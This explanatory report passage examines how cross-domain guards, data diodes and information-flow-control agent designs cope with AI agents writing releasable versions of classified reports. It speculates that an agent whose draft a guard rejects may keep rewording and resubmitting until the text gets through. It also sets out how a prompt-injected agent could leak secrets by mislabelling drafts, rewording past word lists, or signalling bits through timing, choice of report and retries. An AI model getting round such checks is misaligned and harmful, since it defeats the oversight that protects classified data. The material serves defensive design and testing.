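After the disclosure officer approves the partner's version, the draft must still pass through a cross-domain guard, because the headquarters and the partner's staff work on different networks. The Pentagon has had written rules for such crossings since at least 1997, and engineers build guards to stop spies as well as accidents. But several of a guard's checks rely on things a human sender normally provides, such as an honest label or a manageable number of files, and an AI agent may not provide them even when nobody has hijacked it.

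### What a guard is and who approves it

The headquarters and the partner may both work on Secret networks and still need a guard between them. According to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), a network's security domain depends on its full marking, which includes both the classification level and the countries allowed to see the data. SIPRNet and the Secret networks that the United States shares with allies are therefore different domains. A system that connects two domains is officially called a cross-domain solution. People often call the whole system a "guard", but strictly the guard is the part that filters data, typically on the way out.

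A guard blocks everything by default, inspects the content of each file or message, and passes only what matches rules that administrators wrote in advance. Firewalls, by contrast, mostly control network connections between systems at the same level.

The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) allows data to flow between domains only for an essential mission need and once officials have accepted the risk. A unit must choose a guard from an approved list unless nothing on the list will do the job. The National Security Agency sets the security requirements for guards and oversees their testing (*National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*), and it runs a programme called Raise the Bar to improve them. According to Adam, the agency updates the requirements every year to deal with new threats, and they cover every guard that the US government operates or sells to foreign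 militaries. A new guard takes two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars.

The underlying safeguards are listed in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Its control on information flow has extensions for content filters, one-way devices and human review. The NSA keeps its detailed requirements on government networks that the public can't reach, so the fullest public descriptions of the checks come from Australia. The main one is *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The directorate's *Gateways* (2026) contains the binding rules.

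British advice has recently moved away from treating the guard as a single device. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used to publish 13 principles, each describing a protection against one type of attack, as UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reported. In May 2026 it issued new guidance, and its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross domain security as "not just a single appliance" but a way of managing risk across whole flows of data. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* summarises the new model as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves. On that view, security staff have to assess the agent that writes the partner's version as well as the device at the border.

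### The sender, the connection and the label

Real guards arrange their checks in different ways, but an outgoing file might meet them roughly in the following order.

The guard first authenticates the sender by confirming that the account is genuine and may submit files for that destination. The Australian Signals Directorate expects this of every account, including software accounts, so an agent with its own account can comply. The guard also checks the file's provenance, confirming that it came from the expected system and that nobody altered it on the way.

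The government has vetted any human sender with a valid login, can prosecute them, and in Australia must train them before they may use a cross-domain solution. The login also normally means that this person chose what is in the file. When the sender is a hijacked agent, the guard correctly confirms that the account is genuine and the file is intact, but an outsider chose part of the content. The agent is a confused deputy here too. If the disclosure officer submits the agent's draft from their own account, the guard has no sign that software wrote it.

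*Cyber security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that cyber security agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States jointly recommend giving AI agents few privileges and temporary credentials. They also recommend keeping a person accountable for whatever an agent does. Temporary credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen login, but they do little against planted text that hijacks an agent, because the attacker doesn't need to steal a login.

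Next, the guard ends the sender's connection on the high side, takes out the data, and starts a separate connection on the other side, often with a different protocol. For example, it may receive a file over TCP, which needs replies from the recipient, and send it on over UDP, which doesn't. This step works as well against an agent as against a person because it assumes nothing about the sender. An agent on the internet can open a web address and read the response within the same task, but an agent behind a guard can only submit a file for inspection.

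The guard then reads the file's label. In a fixed-format message, it compares the classification field with the highest level the destination may receive. In an ordinary document, it searches the text or file properties for protective markings. The guard would block a draft marked NOFORN at this step.

This check works only if the label is right. The Department of Defense requires staff to mark information correctly before it crosses. A human author is trained in the marking rules and risks their career by getting them wrong. The headquarters agent would label its own draft by carrying over the markings of the paragraphs it drew on. It might lose track of which paragraph a detail came from, combine releasable facts into something that should be secret, or, if an attacker controls it, mark a stolen detail as releasable. In each case the label would still be valid in form, so the guard's check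 would not catch the error.

Administrators can avoid part of the problem by not letting the model write labels. Ordinary software could record every document the agent opens and give the draft the strictest of their markings, which only a person could lower. The guard would then stop almost every draft until someone lowered its marking, which is safer but much slower.

### The format, the words and the file

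If the label is acceptable, the guard checks the format. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's rules, it accepts only approved file types and checks that each file follows the specification for its type. It also unpacks archives, decrypts encrypted files, and blocks anything it can't inspect. For fixed-format messages, it can check each field against a schema that lists the field's allowed values.

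Format checks depend less on the sender's honesty than label checks do, because a sender can't put a sentence into a field that accepts only a date. They work less well the more freedom the format leaves the sender. The hypothetical release form in the discussion of covert channels could carry at most 12.5 bits, but a document format accepts any text, so a stolen sentence would pass the check.

Agents push organisations towards formats that guards check less reliably. HSToday's *Information Dominance in the AI Era*, by Adam Maruyama of the guard maker Everfox, explains that networks traditionally exchanged structured data and discarded whatever did not fit, whereas generative AI works on text, images, audio and video. Maruyama was discussing data moving up to train or supply a model, but the headquarters agent has the same effect in the other direction, because it makes prose for the partner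 easy to produce. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that more complex data makes it harder to be confident in the checks, and recommends restricting the types of data a guard handles.

The guard also searches for forbidden words on a "dirty word list", which might contain code names, programme names and markings that should never appear on the destination network. A match blocks the file or quarantines it for a person to review.

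A guard's word list can catch a careless person who pastes a paragraph from the wrong document, because the paragraph usually contains code words. An agent usually rewords its material, and a good summary drops the sort of terms on the list. Suppose a compartmented report says, under a code name, that a source in a port office expects a certain ship to sail on the 14th. The agent writes that the ship will probably sail on the 14th. No listed word remains, but a reader who knows how few people had the sailing date could infer that one of them is the source.

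Human spies can reword material too, and the Australian Signals Directorate already says that word filters alone will not stop deliberate theft. But an agent rewords everything, even in legitimate work, so rewording is no longer a sign that someone is trying to hide something.

When a guard rejects a person's file, the person may have to ask a security officer what went wrong. An agent told to get a report to the partner might instead revise the text and resubmit it until the guard accepts it, even with no attacker involved. This is a guess about behaviour, though agents that meet obstacles often look for another way to finish a task. The simplest remedy is to send every rejection to a person and keep it out of the agent's input.

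The guard then cleans the file. One common method, content disarm and reconstruction, takes a file apart, discards whatever doesn't conform to the file type, and builds a new copy from the rest. The guard may also convert a Word document to PDF, or a PDF to plain text, and remove metadata such as the author's name and earlier versions, where people often leave secrets without knowing it. Cleaning removes these secrets just as well when software wrote the file, and it destroys most data that an attacker has hidden in the file's structure.

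Cleaning a file leaves the meaning of its text unchanged, because the file would otherwise be useless. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the ideal result as a file whose underlying data has changed while its business information is intact. Cleaning therefore preserves a stolen fact in a well-formed sentence, because the software cannot distinguish it from other business information.

The same limit applies to reports coming in. Cleaning protects the Secret network against malware in documents, which would have been useful against a worm like agent.btz. But planted text works through its meaning, so the instructions in a news article can survive a conversion that would destroy a malicious program. Conversion to plain text does turn white or tiny words into ordinary ones, which a person can notice if anyone reads the converted copy.

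### The reviewer and the record

For some transfers, a person has to review the file before the guard releases it. Some organisations do this before the file reaches the guard, which then only checks for a record of the approval. An agent's account must not be able to create that record. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants the approval process to confirm that the file passed through the earlier filters, for instance by checking a digital signature that the filtering software adds.

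The reviewer is the only check that can judge meaning. But according to guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, people are bad at finding hidden content without technical help, and may do worse as the material gets longer or more frequent. The reviewer also has to know the subject well enough to judge whether the material is sensitive. Agents make review harder because they write quickly and at length on many subjects.

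If tracing a draft's statements back to their sources takes 10 minutes, checking 20 drafts a day would take one officer three hours and 20 minutes. If agents raise the number to 200, the work would take more than 33 hours a day, or over four full eight-hour shifts. A single officer would have less than two and a half minutes for each draft, which is enough time to read a page but not to check it.

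Most of those drafts will be harmless. Josh Wallin, the analyst who discussed the Pentagon's classification plans with Lawrence, thinks the great majority of information isn't sensitive enough for a wrong marking to matter much. But a reviewer who approves several hundred harmless drafts in a row gets used to approving, and people tend to miss things they rarely see.

A guard releases each file that passes its checks and records the transfer. It also monitors the size, number and timing of files, and raises an alert or blocks traffic that exceeds a threshold or arrives at an unusual hour. Administrators set those thresholds for normal human traffic, which means office hours and a limited number of files. An agent can work all night. If the thresholds stay the same, legitimate agents will set off constant alerts, and if administrators raise them, a hijacked agent has more room to leak data.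 An agent with a fixed daily task might be easier to monitor than a person because its traffic should hardly vary, but administrators have to set a separate threshold for it.

The Australian Signals Directorate requires organisations to examine a sample of recorded transfer events at least every three months. These checks are meant to find failures in the guard and would be a very weak way to catch leaks. At 200 releases a day, the headquarters would send about 18,000 in 90 days. If 10 of them leaked something and auditors checked 100 at random, the sample would have about a 5 per cent chance of including any of the 10. The auditors would then have to recognise the leak. The guard's record shows what left and which rules it met, but investigators would need the agent's own log to find out which documents it had opened before writing the draft.

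### What a diode does instead

A data diode physically allows data to move in only one direction. A typical design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so the receiving end cannot send a signal back. This closes the timing channel that Moskowitz and Kang described, because no acknowledgement can return, but the sending side may have to send data more than once in case some is lost.

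Unlike a guard, which filters data by content or label, a diode only restricts the direction in which data can flow. If the headquarters imports its news articles and outside reports through a diode, a hijacked agent can't send anything out along that path, however it words or labels the data. The hardware enforces this, so the protection doesn't weaken when the model improves or the reviewer is tired. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends diodes partly because an intruder who gets in along a path can't use the same path to take data out. Between a Secret network and any other network, Australia allows only diodes that have completed its strictest evaluation.

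An inward diode doesn't stop planted text from arriving, and it can't help with the partner's version of a report, which has to travel outwards. Two-way traffic usually runs through a pair of diodes, one for each direction, with separate filters on each path. The outward diode stops the partner's network from sending anything back along it, but it passes whatever the filters allow, including a stolen detail that looks like part of the report.

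If the headquarters only read reports and never released any, a diode would close this way out completely. Because it does release them, it can at least keep the outward path as narrow as possible by sending only the partner's version through the guard and leaving everything else the agent writes with no electronic way off the network.

### Agents that reach across the boundary themselves

Some agents may also use tools that cross the boundary directly, instead of only producing a file for somebody to release. The British guidance covers this kind of traffic, including calls to services in other environments. In The Hacker News, Everfox's chief executive, Dave Wajsgras, asks where an agent is "reaching back out", and wants every call to a database or a coalition partner to respect the classification boundary.

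An agent's query to a lower network can leak information even when it only asks for data. If an agent on SIPRNet looks up a port's tide tables for a certain date in an unclassified database, the request has to travel down to the unclassified network. Anyone who can read the database's log can then see that somebody on a Secret network is interested in that port on that date. An analyst might make a few such searches a day and think about how they look, but an agent might make hundreds, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Administrators can avoid this by copying the whole database up through a data diode, so that every search stays on the classified network. The copy takes up storage and gets out of date between transfers.

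Access solutions, which let a user on a high-side computer see and operate a desktop on a lower network, have a related problem. According to Adam, they are the most widely deployed type of cross-domain system. They move no files, only the user's keystrokes and mouse movements down and a picture of the screen back up. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that a user may type something into the wrong domain, by accident or on purpose.

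Typing speed roughly limits how much a person can leak by retyping documents. At 40 words a minute, a 3,000-word memo takes 75 minutes. An agent that operates a computer through its screen could enter the memo as fast as the system accepts keystrokes. Nobody has reported such a leak, and administrators can prevent it by keeping agents off these systems or by limiting keystrokes to the speed of a human typist.

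### The case for the guard

Guards remain useful against leaks made by agents because they apply their rules to a file's content regardless of who wrote it. The Australian Signals Directorate says that the source of a threat is unlikely to matter, and that designers should expect every kind of attacker. Its list of attackers already includes deceived insiders, and outsiders who send malicious software up to the high side so that data leaks back down through the return path. A planted instruction that makes an agent leak into the partner's version follows the same route, with text in place of software.

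Guards also go through far more testing than the commercial products in which researchers found EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. A US Air Force guard called X-ARBITOR reached the approved list only after months of laboratory assessment, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR*. A guard has to go back to a laboratory after any change. A properly configured guard would not forward the kind of image request EchoLeak relied on, because it passes only the few services its rules name.

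Bulk theft should be especially hard. A hijacked agent that tried to send a thousand documents, an encrypted archive or a copy of a database would run into the format checks, the volume thresholds or both. A short secret in well-written prose, under a label that permits its release, may still get through. Guards have never been very good at stopping a human spy from sending such a message either, and a spy can also memorise the secret or carry it out on paper. An agent has to use the network's paths, so administrators can force everything it sends through one guard, which they can't do with a person.

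An agent will also tolerate rules that staff would resist. A headquarters could make its agent fill in a form for every release and ban all free text, and the agent would not complain or switch to a thumb drive, as people have done when official channels were slow. Adam lists reduced use of removable drives among the benefits of cross-domain systems. This advantage is lost if the partner insists on prose.

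No laboratory appears to have published a test of a guard against leaks written by an AI agent. The NSA may have done one privately, since it runs the official testing programme and keeps its detailed requirements off the public internet. The two Everfox articles raise the problem but report no test, and the company sells the kind of product they recommend. The nearest public evidence is ShadowLeak, in which ChatGPT's software let an employee's details through because the model had changed their form. That was a consumer-style web product with no word list, schema or reviewer. The idea that agents weaken guards is therefore an inference from how the checks work.

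A laboratory could test, without using real secrets, whether agents are better than people at getting secrets past a guard and its reviewers. It could put invented facts into a mock archive, ask both people and agents to write releases from it, and instruct some of each to slip in a fact that they should withhold. It would then count how many of these facts got through. If people and agents did equally well, the main danger would come from the number of drafts the agents submit, which the headquarters could limit.

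### Faster sharing and automated classification

Two current policies will probably increase the number of drafts and reduce the human attention each one receives. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which promised models at all classification levels, also aims to move data between networks faster. Intelligence Community News' *Everfox launches new high-speed guard*, which relays the company's announcement, says the strategy calls for "accelerating cross-domain data access and removing barriers to sharing information". Everfox was advertising a product that it says fits the strategy, so it has a reason to stress this part.

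Guards can get faster without weakening their checks, because faster hardware can apply the same word list or schema to more files. Everfox's new High Speed Guard, launched in August, carries full-motion video and military messages, and the company says it has completed testing for the NSA's approved list and meets the Raise the Bar requirements. But faster hardware can't make the disclosure officer read faster. If commanders come to expect releases in seconds, they will want to shorten the officer's review, which is the only step where anyone considers what the draft means.

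The 2015 policy asked officials to balance the operational need for each flow against its risk. That still seems the right test for an agent, as long as officials repeat it when the agent starts using the flow. A flow they approved for 20 human-written reports a day carries a different risk once software writes 200, even if the guard, format and destination are the same. The Australian Signals Directorate notes more generally that an old risk assessment doesn't automatically cover a new use.

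Classification may also become partly automatic through the Pentagon's trial of the Air Force's classification system, which must start by early April 2027. Lawrence reports that the memo ordering the trial describes the eventual system as the "single, digital authoritative reference". This could mean a searchable library of officials' past decisions or software that makes the decisions, and the two would affect a guard very differently.

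The staff who mark documents and write word lists often work from outdated guidance. A library with one current version would help a guard's label check catch more mistakes. It could also reduce over-classification, which tempts people to find ways around the guard.

Letting software decide how a document is marked or whether it is released would be a bigger change. The label check is only as reliable as the judgement behind the label, and until now that judgement has come from a person, whether or not that person wrote the draft. In the headquarters example, one model could write the partner's version and another could choose its marking, and the guard would then confirm that the marking was valid. If both models read the same planted instruction, it might mislead them both. An automated release system such as Maven's disclosure portal could leave even less to people if nobody has to approve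 each product.

The Pentagon has not given the details needed to judge how likely planted text is to affect both the drafting agent and the classification software. It did not immediately answer questions about which models the trial would use. Planted text would be much less likely to affect both if the classification software never read the draft's outside sources and came from a different company than the drafting agent. The trial covers a small deployment, and nothing in the memo connects it to guards or to agents that write for partners. These questions would be easier to settle during the trial than after the whole department starts relying on the result.

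## Designing agents so that secrets cannot flow out

A cross-domain guard can't recognise a stolen detail in a well-written release, so the headquarters gains more from an agent that can't put the detail there. Designers can remove one of the three abilities that theft requires, or they can leave the agent all three and have ordinary software block each action that would send a secret to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

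### Taking one ability away

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. It also recommends that a person approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as sending data off the network, and that the people who design or run the system, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval.

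A headquarters that followed this advice could not run the example agent, whose job is to read Secret reports. But the Pentagon made agreements in the same month as the guidance to put commercial AI on clouds for data classified Secret and higher. The National Security Agency, which helped write the guidance, is part of the same department.

The guidance isn't binding, and it isn't entirely consistent. It limits agents to low-risk tasks but also describes controls for high-stakes ones, such as approval by several agents and a person. It recommends widening an agent's access in stages as evaluations justify it, so the agencies probably expect some sensitive uses eventually. If so, they and the Pentagon disagree mainly about whether the controls are ready.

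The headquarters could instead keep the agent's access to secrets and remove outside text. This is difficult because the archive contains many older reports that quote news articles, intercepted messages and partners' reporting. Removing the agent's ability to send is easier. The headquarters could build an agent that only writes summaries for fully cleared officers, but that agent would not help the partner.

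Information flow control is a finer version of the same idea. Software labels data by secrecy and source, and blocks any action that would send the data somewhere its labels forbid. The agent can then read secrets, read outside text and send messages, as long as no message combines them in a forbidden way.

### Where the label rules come from

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research organisation MITRE, wrote rules for a military computer that people with different clearances could share. A program may read only data at or below its own level, and may write only to places at or above the level of what it reads. Engineers shorten this to "no read up, no write down".

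The ban on writing data down to a lower classification level was a precaution against software. The Air Force could trust a cleared officer not to copy a Secret file into an unclassified one, but any program the officer ran might be a Trojan horse. The rule fits a hijacked agent well because the agent is in the same position as such a program.

Three years later the computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave the labels a general mathematical form. Any two labels have a combined label at least as strict as both, so mixing data never lowers its label. If a program mixes a Secret report from one compartment with a Secret report from another, the result belongs to both compartments, and only people with access to both may read it.

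Rules about reading and writing files miss a secret that travels some other way, as in the Unix example where one program learns a bit from whether it can delete a folder. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer dealt with this in 1982 by defining noninterference in terms of what an observer sees. For any two secrets s₁ and s₂ and any public input p,

view(s₁, p) = view(s₂, p).

If the headquarters agent had this property, the partner would receive the same releases, word for word, whatever the NOFORN reports contained. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the probability of each possible release would have to stay the same whatever the reports contained. This condition is very hard to meet because everything in a language model's input can affect its wording.

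### The example agent with labels

Two Microsoft systems give each item two labels that suit the headquarters well. One lists the people who may read the item, and the other records whether an outsider could have written any of it.

Let R(x) be the set of people who may read item x. When a model produces a new item y from items x₁ to xₙ, only people on every list may read the result:

R(y) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ).

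The new item counts as trusted only if every item it came from is trusted. Software then lets the agent send y to a group of recipients Q only if every recipient is on the list:

Q ⊆ R(y).

A separate rule covers actions that could do damage, such as deleting a file. Software allows these only if the agent chose them while everything in its input was trusted.

Suppose an officer asks for a partner's version of a new report that quotes a news article.

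| What the agent does | Who may read its input afterwards | Is its input still trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the officer's request | Headquarters and partner staff | Yes |
| Opens the new report, with the news article in it | Headquarters and partner staff | No |
| Opens an older Secret report marked NOFORN | Headquarters staff only | No |
| Tries to send its draft to the partner | Software refuses, because the partner's staff are not on the list | No |

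The refusal doesn't depend on whether the article contained planted instructions or whether the model followed them. If the agent had opened only releasable reports, the software would have let the draft through. Planted text could then have distorted the draft, but it could not have revealed anything the partner wasn't allowed to read.

### Hiding outside text from the planner

With labels alone, an agent completes far fewer tasks, because the first piece of outside text makes everything after it untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Adding label checks to a plain agent cut the share of messaging tasks it completed from 93 to 20 per cent, and the share of banking tasks from 99 to 38 per cent.

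Most newer designs reduce this loss by dividing the work between two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model chooses the tool calls without ever seeing outside text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

CaMeL, which a team from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, has the planner write a program. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value in it and checks each tool call against a policy. To extract something from a document, the program passes the document to the quarantined model and stores the answer without showing it to the planner. Planted text can't add a step to a plan that already exists, but the planner has to foresee every case in which a document's contents should change what happens next.

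CaMeL has no proof that its tracking catches every leak, and *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two that it misses. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. A program can therefore leak information by changing a public variable only if a secret has a certain value. If the variable stays the same, it keeps its public label, but anyone who sees it can infer that the secret does not have that value. J. S. Fenton described this technique in 1974.

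The other leak is in the software around the interpreter. When a policy check stops a program, this software lets the planner try again. Whether the check stops the program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it, and the labels don't cover the retry loop. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take 256 attempts. Both leaks need a program written to exploit them, and an attacker who can only plant text can't easily get one from a planner that never reads that text. The leaks matter more if the attacker is an insider who gives the planner its instructions.

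Costa and colleagues' FIDES system is more flexible. It hides a tool's result from the planner only if showing it would make the planner's label stricter. The planner then gets a placeholder, which it can pass to another tool without seeing the hidden result. It can also send the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers, or open the placeholder, after which software may block its later actions.

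How much this helps depends on the task. The planner can have a report summarised and the summary sent to a named officer without ever reading the report. But the headquarters agent also has to search for earlier reports on the same subject, so its planner needs the subject. The quarantined model could choose it from a fixed list, so that planted text could influence the search only by changing that choice.

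In tests by Costa and colleagues, FIDES blocked every real attack in the benchmark when its policy checks were on, while 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner sometimes opened a placeholder and followed instructions it found there. The guarantee therefore comes from the checks, and separating the planner from outside text mostly helps the agent get more work done under the rules.

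The guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is weaker than noninterference. It prevents a secret from being copied into something an unauthorised person receives, but it doesn't cover what that person could infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive because it would essentially apply Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing down to a whole session, forbidding an agent to write anything public after reading anything secret.

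Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, separate the two models' permissions as well as their inputs. The agent that reads outside text has its own login, which gives access only to public or harmless resources, so even a complete hijack of that agent gives the attacker little. The trusted agent keeps the user's full access and refers to outside text by number. Before it can use such text in a sensitive action or follow instructions found there, software shows the user where the text came from and asks for permission.

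No attack succeeded against this system on two benchmarks, but Kim and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the user gets a warning. A user who approves without reading the warning would let the attack through. The system's labels also record only whether data is trusted, not who may read it. In one of the paper's examples, the agent emails a user's calendar to a colleague without a warning because the user trusts the calendar. At the headquarters, a Secret report written entirely by the staff would also be trusted, so the agent could send it to the partner by mistake without a warning.

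### A proof that covers every program

LLMbda, by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language for writing agents. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model, since anything in a conversation can affect the next reply. A program can copy the conversation, let the model read outside text in the copy, and then discard the copy. CaMeL and FIDES build the division between two models into their design, whereas LLMbda lets the programmer set it up to suit the task.

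The central theorem is a version of noninterference for programs that make random choices and may never finish. If two starting states differ only in what an observer isn't allowed to see, the observer can't tell them apart from the results, except through differences in whether the runs finish. This holds for every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running.

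Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, has verified the theorem. The interpreter that calls the model is also written in Lean, and the proofs are about that interpreter, so there is no separate product that might behave differently from the design. CaMeL's two leaks show why this is valuable, since both occurred where the tracking stopped.

The theorem still depends on people to label each source correctly and put a check in front of every tool that sends data out. Garby and colleagues also list as a limitation that their model treats all data sources as part of the program. A real headquarters has file servers and mail systems outside the program.

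Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, first writes its plan and corrects it in a simulated bank, where nothing is secret or hostile. Only then does it run the plan on the real data, so errors that depend on that data never shape the plan. On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 75 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for CaMeL with its policy checks on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

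Both successful attacks came from one task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot show whether a bill is genuine. Randori could make the payment because its planner is allowed to endorse outside data (mark it as trusted). When Garby and colleagues removed this ability, the attack failed, but the share of tasks completed fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points on the two models they tested.

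The comparison with CaMeL deserves some caution because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, its designers tested both systems, and there were so few tasks that the margins of error overlap. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never have used, so those pairs are a weak test of the labels. The proof is a better reason than the benchmark to prefer LLMbda.

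Even a proven checker gives little protection if a hijacked agent can alter it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs its policy checks at a higher hardware privilege level than the agents, in memory that the cloud operator can't read. Omega also keeps a log that reveals tampering. It could suit a headquarters whose agent runs in a contractor's classified cloud, though it doesn't defend against physical attacks or side channels such as timing.

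### The cost in finished work

The table compares the measured costs. The tests used different tasks and models, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. Garby and colleagues reported the figures for CaMeL and Randori and the result for TypeGuard, which checks an agent's code against security rules before running it.

| System | AgentDojo tasks and model | Comparison | With the rules enforced | Successful attacks with the rules enforced |
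|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% with policy checks off | 37.5% | 0 of 231 completed runs |
| FIDES | Banking, GPT-4o | 98.8% for a plain agent | 52.5% | 0 |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | All four areas, a 2024 model | 81.4% for a plain agent | 61.9% | 0, counting warnings as stops |
| TypeGuard | Messaging | 71.4% with policies off | 38.1% | 0 of 105 |
| Randori | Banking, GPT-5.2 | Not tested without rules | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

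Some of the loss comes from mistakes that better models should avoid. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that their system failed and a plain agent completed, and attributed about three-quarters of the failures to the model mishandling the numbered references or its questions to the untrusted agent. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the stronger o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks, up from 41 per cent. Both models are long out of date, so a current one would probably do better.

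The rest of the loss comes from the tasks themselves. The TypeGuard paper notes that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", and a more capable model cannot remove that conflict. Producing the partner's version is such a task whenever it draws on NOFORN paragraphs.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of secure designs. A plain agent needs a person to approve each risky action, and the benchmarks have ignored that work. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a plain agent finished only 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without asking anybody. Adding labels raised this to 35.5 per cent, and FIDES reached 50.1 per cent, because an agent doesn't need to ask about actions that its software can prove safe.

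Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1 per cent. It is built on FIDES, but its planner can take the rules into account when planning. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document, so an agent carrying out ten items from an emailed list asks once instead of ten times.

Asking people for approval less often also makes careless approval less likely. Kim and colleagues' system still raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asks about every tool call. With 200 drafts a day, the system would raise about 300 alerts. It also used 91 per cent more tokens than a plain agent, a modest increase for protecting secrets.

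### Labels that only rise

All of these figures come from simulated offices, banks and websites. Nobody has published a test on classified documents, which would need a stricter rule. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if every recipient may read it, or if the agent decided to send it before seeing any outside text. The second condition assumes that the user meant to share the data. On a Secret network, wanting to share a report does not authorize an officer to release it, so the software would have to check the recipients every time. This check would also stop the agent from sending a file to an unauthorized recipient at an insider's request, but it would probably lower the share of tasks completed.

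Classified work has an advantage over these benchmarks because staff already mark classified documents paragraph by paragraph, whereas researchers had to invent labels for AgentDojo's emails and bank records. The classification markings record only secrecy, so the headquarters would have to add labels that show which text came from outside.

The greater difficulty is label creep, which narrows who may read an agent's output, just as the recipient limit on internal email does. If one older report in ten is NOFORN and an agent opens ten at random to write a summary, the chance that none is NOFORN is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With 20 reports it is 12 per cent. Software would therefore refuse to release most summaries to foreign partners, including many that used nothing from a NOFORN report.

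Over-classification makes this worse. If cautious staff mark two reports in ten as NOFORN, the chance that none of ten reports carries the marking falls to 11 per cent. The problem would be worse for an agent with a memory, because one restricted document could raise the label of everything it wrote afterwards.

Starting a new session for each product stops labels from carrying over. Placeholders also help, since a hidden paragraph doesn't raise the planner's label until the planner opens it. Costa and colleagues mention another remedy, in which software identifies the parts of the input that affected the model's answer and reruns the model with only those parts. If a NOFORN report made no difference, the second answer doesn't inherit its label. This could unblock many harmless summaries, but it can't help when the partner needs something that only a NOFORN paragraph contains.

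### Exceptions for release

Somebody has to lower such a paragraph's label before anything in it can be released. The Bell-LaPadula model has a similar exception, which lets certain trusted programs write information to a lower classification level. At the headquarters, the disclosure officer makes the exception by approving a draft and lowering its label. The software will then send the draft, including any detail that a hijacked model has worked into the wording.

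Kolluri and colleagues deliberately gave Prudentia no way to lower secrecy labels. They argue that whether private information may be released depends too much on the situation, so a person should approve each action. This is sensible for an office assistant, but an officer at the headquarters would still have to read drafts.

Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing outside text in LLMbda can't release a secret, however often a program does it. The same theorem covers programs that lower secrecy labels instead. It still guarantees that outside text can't be passed off as trusted, but it no longer protects the secrets, whose safety then depends on whoever lowered the labels.

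Under a condition that security researchers call robust declassification, software would let the officer lower a draft's secrecy label only if no outside text had influenced the draft or the request to release it. Planted text could then never cause a release. The condition would work for paragraphs that the headquarters wrote from its own observations, but it would fail for much intelligence reporting, because an intercepted message is both secret and written by an outsider.

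The other way to keep an exception narrow is to limit how much information it releases. FIDES can do this by letting through only answers that contain a few bits. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor can't tell from a given run whether such an answer was released intentionally or leaked. In LLMbda, the programmer must write every exception as an explicit command, which an auditor can find. This is a reason for the headquarters to use a form with a few fixed fields and a written exception for each, rather than a general permission to release short answers.

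### Signals the guarantees leave out

Suppose the agent has read a secret and then sends the partner one of two reports. The software allows the message because every recipient may read either report, but the choice between them can reveal one bit of the secret. The order in which Claude opened links on Ayush Paul's site was the same kind of signal. FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover this. LLMbda does, because it also labels the decisions that lead to an action, and it would refuse to send either report once the secret had influenced the choice.

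Neither guarantee covers leaks through timing. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network messages from their model, and the LLMbda theorem covers only the final result and conversation. The headquarters would therefore still need to send its releases at fixed hours.

The LLMbda theorem also doesn't cover whether a run finishes, which matters because software that enforces labels stops runs on purpose. Garby and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can reveal, based on how often runs fail. If 2 per cent of runs fail with one secret and 4 per cent with another, the statistical distance between the finished results is at most the average of the two rates, 0.03, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

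That limit applies to a single run. A partner who expects a release at each of 20 fixed times a day could learn up to one bit from whether each one arrives, and at that rate a 256-bit key would take 13 days to leak. The headquarters can prevent this by having an officer write any missing release from releasable sources and send it at the usual time.

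## Detecting a leaking agent and the case reported from a Pentagon network

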